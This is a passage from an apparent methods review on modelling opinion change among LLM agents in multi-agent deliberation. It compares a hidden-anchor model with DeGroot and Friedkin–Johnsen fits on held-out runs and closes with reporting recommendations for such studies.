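*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* leaves the belief inside the language model and infers what pulls on it from how the agent's answers change. Each agent has a hidden anchor, a position that attracts it whatever its neighbours say. With one neighbour *j*, agent *i*'s opinion changes by

x_i(k+1) = x_i(k) + α[x_j(k) − x_i(k)] + β[b_i − x_i(k)]

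Here α is the pull of the neighbour, β the pull of the anchor and b_i the anchor's position. Suppose an agent is at .40, its neighbour stays at .60 and the anchor is at .90, with α = .2 and β = .3. The agent moves to .40 + .04 + .15 = .59, and one round later to about .69. It has then passed its neighbour, which can't happen under DeGroot or Friedkin–Johnsen. The researchers fit α, β and b_i to the observed changes by least squares.

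The researchers had groups of three agents diagnose diseases from symptoms and revise their probabilities over five rounds. They instructed the agents not to write out their reasoning, though the agents briefly explained their predictions afterwards. The study covers ten cases, each run three times on three models. To check for overfitting, the researchers fitted the anchors on two runs of a case and predicted the changes in the third. In the table, a score of 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than predicting the average change, and negative scores are worse than that.

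| Model | DeGroot | Friedkin–Johnsen | Hidden anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | .05 | .04 | .44 |
| Qwen3-32B | .10 | .10 | .08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | .13 | .12 | -.94 |

On new runs, the anchor helped only with Llama. It had looked best for all three models on the runs used for fitting, so a study without new runs would have concluded that all three needed an anchor. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He et al., 2026) found that the classical models fit well, but it used a neutral topic to limit the effect of what the language models already believed. That may have left little for a separate anchor to explain.

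The rule that fits best can also change with the set-up. For GPT-4.1, Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues found that the Friedkin–Johnsen model fitted best in all five runs with ten agents. With twice as many agents and rounds, a model in which everyone drifts towards a common point fitted best in three of five runs.

Estimating anchors requires no model calls beyond the repeated runs, but five rounds provide little information. In 46% to 87% of cases, depending on the model, an agent's estimated pull towards its anchor could not be distinguished from zero. Even a well-measured anchor shows only what an agent is moving towards, not why. In an opinion study, the anchor could come from the persona or from the model's own view, and the researcher would have to change the persona to find out which.

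### What should a paper report?

A paper that uses its agents' reasons as evidence should report:

- The exact model, the date and the reasoning setting, and whether the text is the model's own output or a summary.
- Some complete raw outputs, with the fields in their original order, and how the researchers chose the examples they quote.
- How they obtained the direct answers, and how many of these were long enough to contain reasoning. On maths questions, Ariel and colleagues could estimate that share almost perfectly from 50 questions.
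- The results for each format, including how many answers moved in each direction and how many moved between repeats of the same format.
- The run without peers, and whether its agents still wrote reasons.
- The number of independent runs, with uncertainty calculated from runs and not from agents.
- All four probabilities from any transplant test, where the transplanted text ended and how natural it was in its new prompt.

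If the researchers ran none of these tests, they can still print the reasons as a record of what the agents wrote.

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues recommend reporting the model as carefully as survey researchers report who took part, and using more than one model where possible. When they repeated their experiment with a four-day working week as the topic, the models ranked in a similar order (rank correlation .83). The differences between models were therefore not specific to electric cars, though both topics were about economic policy.
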